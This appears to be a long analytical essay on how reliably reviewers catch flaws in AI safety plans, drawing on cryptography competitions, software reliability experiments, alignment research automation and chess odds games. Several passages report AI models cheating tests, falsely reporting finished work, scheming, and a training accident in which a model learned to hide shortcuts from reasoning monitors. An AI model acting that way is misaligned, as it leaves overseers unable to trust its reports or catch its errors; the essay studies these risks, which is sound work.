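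NIST's selection did worse than the public attacks. Of the 12 designs that were unbroken in early 2019 but fell later, NIST kept 10. Of the 36 others, it kept 18. A secure design had a 50% chance of selection and an insecure one had an 83% chance. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.6, so selection by NIST was mild evidence that a design was insecure. Bernstein calculates that random selection would do this badly less than one time in a hundred.

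That calculation treats the breaks as independent, and he warns that they weren't. Four of the selected designs relied on the same kind of mathematics and fell to the same attack. If those four count as one, NIST kept seven of nine, which looks less damning. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs, and that fast designs may be weaker. He also suggests that selection attracted attackers, who then found flaws they would otherwise have missed. If so, the neglected designs probably contain more flaws than the table shows.

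"Broken" also covers very different degrees of failure. One design, EMBLEM, fell short of the target by a factor of about a hundred, and the attack on it still requires far more computation than anyone can carry out. Another, SIKE, is a strong example of experts approving something with a fatal flaw. It reached the fourth round after more than four years of public scrutiny in the competition, and a few weeks later researchers showed how to break it in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

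Bernstein's blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) describes further progress by attackers, though it doesn't update his count. Papers from October 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 each claim to make attacks somewhat easier on lattice-based systems, the family that includes NIST's main encryption standard. Bernstein also points out that the reference software for that standard has needed three rounds of emergency patches, because attackers could learn secrets from how long the software took to run. His count leaves out such flaws because they are in the software, not the design. An AI safety plan can likewise have a sound design and fail because someone misconfigured a server.

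It is hard to see what "the reviewers will have missed something" predicts unless the speaker gives a rate and a date. Bernstein raises a similar objection to a model which assumes that every design will eventually fail, with the chance of finding a break approaching 100% as people spend longer looking. Any broken design seems to confirm this model, and an unbroken one doesn't count against it because people may not have looked for long enough.

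### How far alignment researchers agree

Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers catch errors planted in AI alignment plans, or followed a large set of approved plans to see which failed. The closest study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested how well AI models can predict which research proposals experienced safety researchers prefer. This first required measuring how far the researchers agree with one another, which is different from measuring how often they miss serious flaws.

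They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal received separate scores from four researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same proposals agreed on the better one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, when one researcher reported strong confidence in a preference, another agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's choice on these pairs 77% of the time. A more conventional measure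 gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs.

The 77% is a figure for easy cases, because the selection removed most of the close calls. It also doesn't measure how often reviewers catch flaws. Two researchers can agree on a proposal because both missed the same mistake in it, or disagree without either having made a mistake. Transcripts of the discussions show both innocent and worrying causes of disagreement. About 21% of disagreements arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which is partly a matter of taste. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work on future AIs, and in 17% someone had misread the proposal.

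The low initial agreement does put a rough limit on how good the researchers' first judgments could have been. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really was better, and that all the researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes. If each was right with probability a, two of them would agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this to 0.53 gives an accuracy of about 62%. If the experts' mistakes tended to coincide, their accuracy would have been even lower. This makes it hard to claim that a quick expert opinion on alignment research is reliable, but it doesn't show that experts would miss a fatal flaw in a safety plan.

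A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion in that time. Discussion and filtering for confidence raised agreement by 15 percentage points, so more time might well raise it further.

AI models did worse than the researchers. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most of the others scored close to 50%, which is chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be off by ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. Still, these results don't support replacing a company's human reviewers with AI.

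The engineer's company could measure its own reviewers instead. It could take twenty plans, have someone outside the review team plant one serious flaw in each, and mix them with twenty unaltered plans. If the reviewers passed two of the twenty altered plans, the estimated miss rate would be 10%, though with so few plans the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The unaltered plans would show how often the reviewers raise false alarms. The company would then have a measured miss rate instead of a guess, but only for the kinds of flaws that the person planting them could think of.

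### Why a panel isn't several separate chances

Companies and journals rarely rely on one reviewer. If five reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A group of mediocre reviewers can therefore be quite good, if they don't all overlook the same things. Suppose instead that nobody on the panel can see 40% of serious flaws, because they all share the assumptions of the field they trained in, and that each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of noticing any other flaw. Each reviewer still catches 30% of flaws overall, so testing reviewers individually wouldn't distinguish this panel from the first. But adding reviewers soon stops helping, because the panel can't catch more than 60% of the flaws however large it gets.

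| Reviewers | Flaws caught if independent | Flaws caught with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 60% |

All 260 readers of the heart trial missed at least one error, the paper's implication that some patient had a negative score on a heart failure scale that has no negative scores. If each reader had independently had the average 5% chance of spotting it, the probability of all 260 missing it would have been about four in a million. Evidently some errors are much harder to spot than average, and having many readers doesn't make up for that.

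The classic evidence on shared mistakes comes from software. In the 1970s, engineers proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and using the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a thousand cases, two or more will fail on the same case only about three times in a million. Engineers used similar schemes in the Airbus A310 and on Swedish railways, and proposed them for nuclear reactors.

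*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Once a program had passed 200 randomly generated tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

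Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. For example, one part of the task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students from both universities made the shared mistakes, so recruiting from separate places hadn't prevented them. Experience hadn't either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several.

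Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, and that testing may remove a programmer's personal slips but leave misunderstandings that many people share. Similarly, a review panel might remove the flaws that at least one member can see, leaving mostly flaws that all of them find hard to see. A second panel with the same background would then find very little, so its clean report would be weak evidence that the plan is sound.

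Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and its designers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had been careful not to overstate the finding, which concerned one fairly small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of work experience, and didn't show that extra versions are useless. Even with the shared mistakes, two programs out of 27 failed together on only about one test in 800. But the finding did undermine the practice of multiplying failure rates together and trusting the tiny number that results. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that for systems which must almost never fail, no feasible experiment could confirm that versions fail independently, so engineers aren't justified in assuming it.

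The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting again with writing many versions of a program, now that AI models write code cheaply. A company could just as cheaply have twenty AI reviewers read every safety plan. If the twenty are copies of one model, they will probably share more blind spots than the 27 students did, so the right-hand column of the table is a better guide than the middle one.

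A panel also has to act on what its members notice. Both columns assume that one reviewer's objection is enough to stop a plan. If the panel rejects a plan only when at least three of its five members see the flaw, five independent reviewers will stop just 16% of flawed plans, which is worse than one reviewer working alone. But if every member has a veto and each wrongly objects to 10% of sound plans, the panel will block 41% of sound plans. It is better to let any member demand an answer to a specific objection and have the panel judge the answer.

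The overlap between reviewers' findings can be used to estimate how many flaws they all missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 flaws in a long plan and another, working separately, finds 12, including 6 of the first reviewer's 10. This suggests that the second reviewer catches about 60% of flaws, so if her 12 are 60% of the total, there are about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. Shared blind spots make this estimate too low, because the overlap can't account for flaws that neither reviewer could see. Even so, the estimate comes from the actual plan and reviewers, and it will sometimes be alarmingly high.

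### Which past cases to compare with

The critic and the engineer now have several real or realistic miss rates and must decide which to apply to his plan. The table shows how much the choice matters, using the earlier formula and assuming no false alarms.

| Source of the miss rate | Miss rate | Chance of a flaw after a pass, if the flaw rate is 10% | If it is 50% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
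| Five independent reviewers who each catch 30% | 17% | 2% | 14% | 60% |
| One year of public attacks on NIST's candidates | 36% | 4% | 27% | 77% |
| Five reviewers with shared blind spots | 42% | 4% | 30% | 79% |
| One *BMJ* reviewer and one major error | 70% | 7% | 41% | 86% |

If half of all plans are flawed, going from the best miss rate here to the worst roughly triples the chance that an approved plan is flawed. Going from a flaw rate of 10% to 90% multiplies that chance by at least 12. People who argue about whether experts can be trusted are therefore often arguing about the miss rate, which matters less than the flaw rate.

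The engineer's reviewers would probably do better than the *BMJ*'s, because journal reviewers are usually unpaid and fit the work in around their jobs, while a company can pay people to spend weeks trying to break a plan. The cryptographers are a closer comparison, both for this reason and because they were thinking about an intelligent adversary. But a cryptographer who finds a break can usually prove it by running the attack. Someone who suspects that a future model would deceive its monitors has no such proof, and the people who wrote the plan can dismiss the suspicion. This suggests a higher miss rate than the cryptographers' 36%. Ord and colleagues mention that hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, but that rate seems too low for either kind of work, because giving a dose is a routine task with a known right answer.

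With this much room for judgment, someone could look up several rates and choose the class that gives the answer they wanted. Bernstein studied all 69 submissions to a famous competition so that he couldn't select designs that suited him. The critic and the engineer could agree on what makes a case comparable before they look up the outcomes. If they can't agree, they can report the range of rates.

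Many people who think alignment is very hard would object that failure rates from medicine and cryptography don't apply because no past case resembles superintelligence. They have a point in general, since when something works in a new way, reasoning about how it works can be better than counting old cases. Computers worked differently from electricity and the telephone, so it would have been foolish to argue that computers could never do office work because those earlier inventions hadn't.

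But if the objection is right and no past case is relevant, the pessimist can't cite spacecraft that exploded after experts approved them, and the optimist can't cite bridges that stayed up. Without base rates, nobody has a reason to put the miss rate at 100% or at 5%.

The reviewers in the reviewer argument are ordinary people reading a document, with the usual limits on their time and the usual tendency to overlook what their colleagues overlook. Seventy years of research on human error still applies to them even though the document is about AI. The system the document describes is new, and the exploit argument depends much more on that system, so there is a better case for exempting it from records of past review.

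A claim that a plan is an exception needs its own evidence, and companies could collect some of it now. If unfamiliar systems are harder to review, reviewers should already miss more flaws in plans for the newest models than in plans for older, better-understood ones. Suppose a company planted similarly subtle flaws in its plans, and its reviewers missed 20% of them for a two-year-old model, 35% for last year's and 50% for the latest. A critic could then reasonably say that 36% is far too low an estimate for a superintelligence, and the engineer would have to explain why the trend should stop. If the miss rate stayed flat while the models became much more capable, the critic would need some other reason to think that the next plan is an exception.

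## Check whether errors are being selected to escape review

One such reason would be selection pressure, which favours outputs that pass a check, whether or not they are sound. A student who gets her marked essays back learns what the marker rewards. That includes clear argument and may include long words, and she will get better at both. After a few terms, her parents can infer less about her arguments from a high mark than they could at first, even though the marker is as careful as ever.

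The miss rates from medicine and cryptography mostly concern flaws that nobody had tailored to get past the reviewers. If a plan comes from something that has learned from its reviewers' past decisions, they may miss flaws much more often than those rates suggest. A critic who suspects this has a better argument than general distrust of experts, because she can name the process and the engineer can check for it.

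### How selection devalues a pass

If 100 of 1,000 research proposals are sound, and reviewers pass 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones, they approve 90 sound and 45 unsound proposals. A third of the approved proposals are then unsound.

Suppose the proposal writers learn to please the reviewers, and unsound proposals start to pass half the time. The reviewers now approve 450 unsound proposals alongside the same 90 sound ones, so 83% of the approved proposals are unsound. Approval used to multiply the odds that a proposal was sound by 18 (0.9 / 0.05), and now it multiplies them by 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5). The approval rate rises from 13.5% to 54%, and a manager who looked only at that rate might think the proposals had improved.

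Without selection, the reviewers would have caught 405 of those 450 unsound proposals and passed the other 45.

Errors can be selected to escape review without anyone intending it. Suppose that authors reword and resubmit each rejected proposal, and that every version of an unsound proposal has an independent 5% chance of passing. After 14 versions, 51% of the unsound proposals will have passed (1 − 0.95¹⁴), along with nearly all the sound ones, and 82% of the approved proposals will be unsound. If the authors instead replace each rejected proposal with an unrelated one, the unsound share of approved proposals stays at a third, however many they write.

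Training an AI on reviewers' approval is more complicated, because it can improve the work as well as hide its faults. Suppose reviewers always reject 855 of the 900 unsound proposals and never reject the other 45, whose flaws they can't see. After each round of training, the AI produces more of the kinds of proposals that passed, in proportion to how much of each kind passed.

| Rounds of training | Proposals that pass | Proposals that are sound | Approved proposals that are unsound |
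|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 93% | 67% | 36% |
| 5 | 94% | 57% | 46% |
| 10 | 96% | 44% | 59% |
| 20 | 98% | 21% | 80% |

The first round helps a lot because it removes the obviously bad work. After that, the share of sound proposals slowly falls, because reviewers wrongly reject a tenth of them each round and never reject the ones with flaws they can't see. The approval rate keeps rising while the work gets worse. Even after 20 rounds, though, the AI writes twice as many sound proposals as it did before training. And if reviewers never rejected a sound proposal, the unsound share of approved work would stay at 31% however long training continued. So showing that selection pressure exists doesn't establish how much damage it does.

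### Handing alignment research to AI agents

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the most careful argument that selection will mislead reviewers of alignment research. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

The argument starts with a plan that several researchers have proposed in some form. A company checks that its present agents aren't scheming, then has them research how to align the next, more capable generation. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents aren't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, and they help assess their successors. An overconfident assessment at any stage could put misaligned agents to work on the next stage.

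Producing such an assessment involves what the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear test of success, unlike checking a mathematical proof. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define what makes it show one. A task is hard to supervise when people make systematic errors in judging it. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. They gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

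Alignment research has at least two important tasks of this kind. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would do something terrible by giving it the chance, so they study stand-ins, such as its honesty in tests or signals inside its network, and have to judge how far the results carry over. Then they have to combine many such results into one estimate. If people's judgments on these tasks are systematically wrong, an agent trained on them will learn the same errors, and the people reviewing its work will tend not to notice.

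Physicists abandoned the aether because they could always run another experiment, but alignment researchers could discover a mistake by deploying a misaligned AI.

Human researchers make undetected errors too, so the paper's argument requires a reason to think that agents' errors will be harder to catch, and the paper gives five.

| Reason | How it could hide an error | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
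| Optimisation pressure | Training rewards work that convinces reviewers, so the remaining errors are ones that convince them | Reasoning about how training works |
| Alien mistakes | Reviewers look for the slips that people make, and agents make different ones | An illustration, and research showing that models can pick up subtle clues about who wrote a text |
| Correlated research | Agents with the same weights and training data get the same things wrong | Reasoning, plus the known fact that copies share weights and data |
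| Volume | Reviewers hurry through more work, and there are more hidden links between results | Earlier research on people who rely on automated systems |
| Arguments that humans can't follow | Nobody can check the step that fails | Conjecture about future AI |

In the example of an alien mistake, an agent builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, but once someone has pointed out the file name, any reviewer can look for it.

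The paper has solid evidence that agents do bad work and misreport it. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. Other models have written convincing proofs of false statements. These figures resemble a flaw rate, and the paper acknowledges that people can catch many of these errors relatively easily at present. But its main claim is about the miss rate. Supporting that claim would require comparing how often reviewers miss errors in agents' research and in similar human research, and the paper cites no such comparison.

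Optimisation pressure is therefore a plausible mechanism, but its strength is unknown. It should be strong if a company trains agents directly on reviewers' approval of their research and convincing the reviewers is easier than being right. It should be weaker if most of the training uses tasks with checkable answers. That case is also a concern in the paper, because skill at checkable tasks may not carry over to the judgments that matter.

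### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can also go wrong when all the research behind it is sound. The paper gives a hypothetical example of ten studies by AI agents, each providing some evidence that the next generation isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how the agents' personalities work.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a reader begins with a 50% chance that the new agents are scheming, and each study halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming drops to 0.1%. But suppose the reader still gives the shared theory a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the studies show nothing. Then

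P(scheming) = 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

This is about a hundred times higher, even though no study contains a mistake on its own terms. An eleventh study based on the same theory would hardly change it, but a study that tested the theory could change it a lot.

A reader can discount a shared theory once she notices it, but the paper points out that other links between results are harder to find. Results can be related as a group even when no two of them are related. They can also become related suddenly. If the next generation of agents learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't fails at once. An agent could simplify the sum by picking out a few key studies, but the result would then depend on the agent's judgment in choosing them.

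### Is a convincing proposal probably correct?

In an earlier online exchange, alignment researchers had argued over a starker version of the problem. One of them imagined every possible text 10,000 bits long, about a page. Perhaps 2²⁰⁰ of these would look to a human reviewer like promising alignment proposals, and perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. An AI that picked a promising-looking text at random would have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of picking one that works, or about one in 10³⁰. Choosing more carefully for how promising a text looks wouldn't help, so the AI would need some other process that favoured proposals that work.

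The replier argued that this count applies equally to people. Human proposals come from the same set of texts, so almost anything a person wrote to look like good alignment work would be persuasive and wrong. The replier thought this was partly true. But better reviewers barely change the result until they are almost perfect, and the replier took this as a sign that the count leaves out the considerations that matter.

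Others defended the distinction between human and AI authors. A person trying to solve the problem makes honest mistakes, which haven't been selected to look sound. She can also examine how she reached her conclusion and explain it to people who know what to look for. An AI might reach its conclusion some other way and then produce reasoning that people like.

This is a better argument than the count because it concerns how authors actually come up with proposals, and no author picks at random from everything that would look promising.

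The participants also disagreed about how much a longer review would help. One guessed that the number of persuasive texts would fall from 2³⁰⁰ for a quick check during training to 2²⁰⁰ for an expert with a month, and to 2¹⁵⁰ for the same expert with five years. On that guess, persuasive texts would still far outnumber correct ones after five years. Another participant agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but expected that with a long review and well-informed critics pointing out flaws, good work would fairly quickly become the easier way to pass, depending on the kind of work.

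Both sides cited cryptography. Recognising a good cipher seems easier than inventing one, which is encouraging. But one participant guessed that designing the standard cipher AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had already spent learning how ciphers fail. If alignment is similar, reviewers might become good at their job, but only after a lot of work that nobody has done yet.

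### Making the evaluators better

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about that work. He separates judging an AI's output from judging the process that produced it. People can use other AIs to help judge outputs, for example by having two of them debate a claim and then judging the point that decides the debate. Such methods are called scalable oversight. Carlsmith isn't sure how much they can achieve, and finds it hard to see them enabling average online gig workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

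Judging the process means studying how an AI behaves on tasks people can check, in order to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. Researchers might also read the AI's internal workings. If the AI isn't scheming, Carlsmith thinks studying its behaviour could be extremely powerful even if researchers can't read much of its internals. A scheming AI might behave well only where people can check, so he treats detecting and preventing scheming as especially important.

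Carlsmith would begin by automating the parts of alignment research that experiments can test. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, these AI researchers could then do a huge amount of work on testing and improving evaluation methods. He is more worried about research that resembles philosophy, where neither experiments nor proofs help much. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major advances in that kind of research.

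One reader objected that people can't easily check what an AI has left out, and gave an example from biology. Some sources put the time that nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters at about one millisecond, and others put it at about ten. The reader believes the shorter figure really measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two cells. Repeating the experiment wouldn't expose the mistake, because it would give one millisecond again. Researchers could usually confirm the mistake if an AI pointed it out, but if the AI reported that the study looked fine, they couldn't confirm that nothing was missing, and the engineer has the same difficulty with his clean report.

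Carlsmith answered that biology and ordinary AI research face this problem too, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it there. Alignment research that resembles those fields should benefit. This is reasonable for experimental alignment research, but companies could sell many drugs and chatbots without learning to evaluate claims about superintelligence.

Carlsmith and the UK institute's researchers mainly disagree about how well anyone can predict an AI's behaviour on tasks that nobody can grade. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests testing this on substitute tasks that can be graded. Non-experts could use an AI's help to judge work that experts can already judge, or agents could work on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. The results would support Carlsmith if non-experts with AI help usually reached the experts'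 verdict, and the paper if they confidently approved work that the experts rejected.

An experiment by researchers working with Anthropic gives encouraging evidence about research that is easy to grade. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and each failure had its own metric. Agents optimising a metric can easily find methods that improve only the metric, but the best method against deception also did well in a separate audit with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large. It also beat ideas from experienced human researchers. The experiment doesn't resolve the main concern raised in the paper, because someone had already worked out how to measure all ten failures.

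### Google's training accident

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which selection hid bad behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Developers often read a model's reasoning to catch shortcuts, so the accident trained the model against one of their checks.

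*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, judging by the words it used, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

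Those percentages understate the growth in silent shortcuts, because the total number of shortcuts was growing too. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects a similar rise in shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end, and about 46 were silent, about four times as many. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem shrank by more than half.

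Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts, although it comes from one small run that Google analysed afterwards. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

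The accident supports the general claim that training against a check can make the check less informative, even when nobody wants that. It is much weaker evidence about the review of alignment research. The model hid shortcuts by leaving out a few sentences, which is easier than writing a safety argument with a flaw that experts can't find. The run also didn't test human reviewers, so it doesn't show how often they would miss the shortcuts. The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run. More training might have reduced that further, or the effect might have levelled off.

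Anthropic has also done this by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. So when a developer says it keeps a check out of training, it's worth verifying that in the training records.

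### How to tell whether selection is at work

Much of the evidence about a particular plan lies in how it came to be, and a company can look most of it up.

| What to look at | Selection is likely if | Selection is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| What trained the author | An AI author learned from these reviewers' approval | It learned from proofs or experiments that don't depend on anyone's opinion |
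| Rejected plans | They come back reworded until they pass | The author fixes the named flaw or drops the plan |
| Unseen drafts | The author wrote hundreds and submitted the most convincing | The reviewers can see all of them |
| The reviewers' methods | The author practised against the same checklist or monitor | The reviewers use some checks that the author has never met |

People respond to these pressures too. A team that needs approval by Friday may learn which words reassure a particular reviewer. But a team writes a few plans a year, while an AI can write thousands of drafts in an afternoon and get feedback on every one.

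A direct test is to keep a second group of reviewers whose verdicts never reach the author. Suppose they are as accurate as the first group, passing 90% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones, but have different blind spots. Without selection, the second group would approve 62% of the proposals that the first group passed. If the author has learned to exploit the first group's blind spots, so that half of the unsound proposals pass, the second group would approve only 19%. A fall that large would be hard to explain without selection. The company would have to keep the second group's verdicts out of training permanently, or the author would learn to get unsound proposals past them as well.

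If the second group agrees with the first, there may be no selection, or both groups may have the same blind spots. Experiments that don't depend on anyone's judgment, where they exist, can help distinguish these possibilities. An exercise that the UK institute's researchers propose can also help. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. This would measure the miss rate for deliberately hidden errors, which might be a reasonable upper estimate of the rate for errors that training has hidden by accident.

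In the invented conversation, the answer depends on who wrote the plan. If the engineer's team wrote it and fixed each fault that people found, there was little selection for errors that escape review, and the ordinary miss rates are a fair starting point. If an AI wrote it after training on which of the company's earlier plans got approved, the critic has good reason to use higher rates.

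## Check whether there is an exploit to find

An author who knows exactly what reviewers overlook can't get a flaw past them if the plan has no flaw. The exploit argument has a similar limit, since nobody, however clever, can use an exploit that doesn't exist.

The argument is easier to judge as three claims:

1. An exploit exists, meaning that some sequence of actions open to the AI would defeat the safeguard, whether or not anyone has thought of it.
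2. The AI can find it.
3. The AI would use it.

The safeguard fails in this way only if all three are true, so

P(AI defeats the safeguard) = P(exists) × P(finds | exists) × P(uses | finds)

Suppose the critic puts these at 60%, 90% and 50%, which multiply to 27%. She then reads about recent progress in AI and becomes certain that the AI would find any exploit that exists. The result rises only to 30%, because she had already put that probability at 90%. A more capable AI might also have more exploits available, since companies tend to give more capable AIs more access and so more possible actions, but she would have to argue for that separately.

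### From "might" to "must"

Nobody can check every action an AI could take, so any plan might have an exploit that nobody has noticed. That doesn't mean every plan has one, though the two claims are easy to confuse. An airport searches every passenger because any of them might be carrying a knife, but hardly any of them are.

Suppose ten plans each have an independent 30% chance of containing an exploit. The chance that at least one does is 97%, and the chance that all ten do is about six in a million. Someone who remembers only that there is bound to be an exploit somewhere may apply the 97% to the single plan she is evaluating.

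To show that all ten plans have an exploit, a critic would need to find a weakness they share. For example, each plan might depend on an employee whom an AI could deceive or bribe. That would be a good argument, and the engineer could respond to it, perhaps by requiring three people to approve any irreversible action.

*Rich domain*, a reference entry on AI alignment, offers a more general reason to expect exploits. It calls a domain "rich" if people can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily use its known rules to prove that some event is impossible. Noughts and crosses on paper is the poorest of its examples, followed by chess and Go, and the real world is the richest. This explains why the engineer can't prove that his plan has no exploit. But both conditions describe the limits of what people know, so a plan could meet both and still have no exploit.

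The entry also says that, for safety, we have to assume an intelligence able to exploit the tiniest loophole in our reasoning. That is a sensible rule for designers, but as a forecast it leaves out the possibility that a safeguard works even though our reasoning about it has a loophole. For example, the collider physicists' safety argument had a loophole, and correcting it revealed no danger.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

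Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to explain how someone could be confident that a superintelligence would win without knowing how it would do so. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they imagine playing against the chess engine Stockfish. They could predict that it would win, but not which moves it would make. They think the same is true of AIs acting in the real world, and that as an AI gets smarter, its success becomes easier to predict even though its actions become harder to predict.

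This can happen even in a game whose rules everyone knows. The rules determine every possible game, but nobody can work out all their consequences. A stronger player knows more of those consequences, so when it makes a move that surprises you, you have probably missed something.

Yudkowsky had set out the conditions for such a prediction years earlier, in *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend offers to drive him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive even though he can't predict a single turn. For that, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, and that the friend plans well enough and knows the city well enough to get him there.

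The friend's wishes correspond to the claim that the AI would use an exploit, and the friend's skill and knowledge to the claim that it could find one. Yudkowsky doesn't list the existence of a road to the airport as a condition, presumably because airports have roads. The road corresponds to an exploit, and we can't assume that a safeguard has one, because its purpose is to prevent exploits.

A commenter on the essay compared the friend to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, but only if the radiators are big enough. On a very cold night, even the best thermostat can't keep a house warm with one small radiator.

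In some games, extra skill soon stops helping. Arbital's reference entry *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. It adds, however, that the computer playing the game is a physical object. If the computer could turn its own circuits into a radio and reach the internet, it could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face, and a draw would no longer be guaranteed. Whether a real computer could do this depends on its circuits, its surroundings and the bystander, not on the rules of noughts and crosses.

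### How large a handicap can skill overcome?

An AI behind safeguards is more like a chess player giving "odds" than one playing an even game. A strong player gives odds to a weaker one by starting with some pieces missing. With enough pieces missing, skill is useless. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* points out that even a weak player would easily beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns.

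People have been poor at guessing where skill stops being enough. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that a grandmaster rated about 2500 should reliably crush AlphaZero, a chess AI, if it played without its queen. (On this scale a master is about 2200 and the best human players are above 2800.) In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated only about 1100, beat the chess engine Stockfish in nine games out of ten when it played without its queen, by avoiding blunders and trading pieces whenever possible. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about twenty games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about thirty more to get a win.

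Stockfish, however, isn't designed to play with missing pieces. It chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so it doesn't set traps that a perfect player would avoid. Volunteers have since adapted another engine, Leela, to play at odds. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, has written three accounts of their games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a contest against 19 strong players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a later challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. A forum post, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, gives the results of three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world.

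| Leela's handicap | Speed | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Nakamura | Leela won 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| A rook | Slow (90 minutes or more) | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| A queen for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | Xiong won 20–14 |
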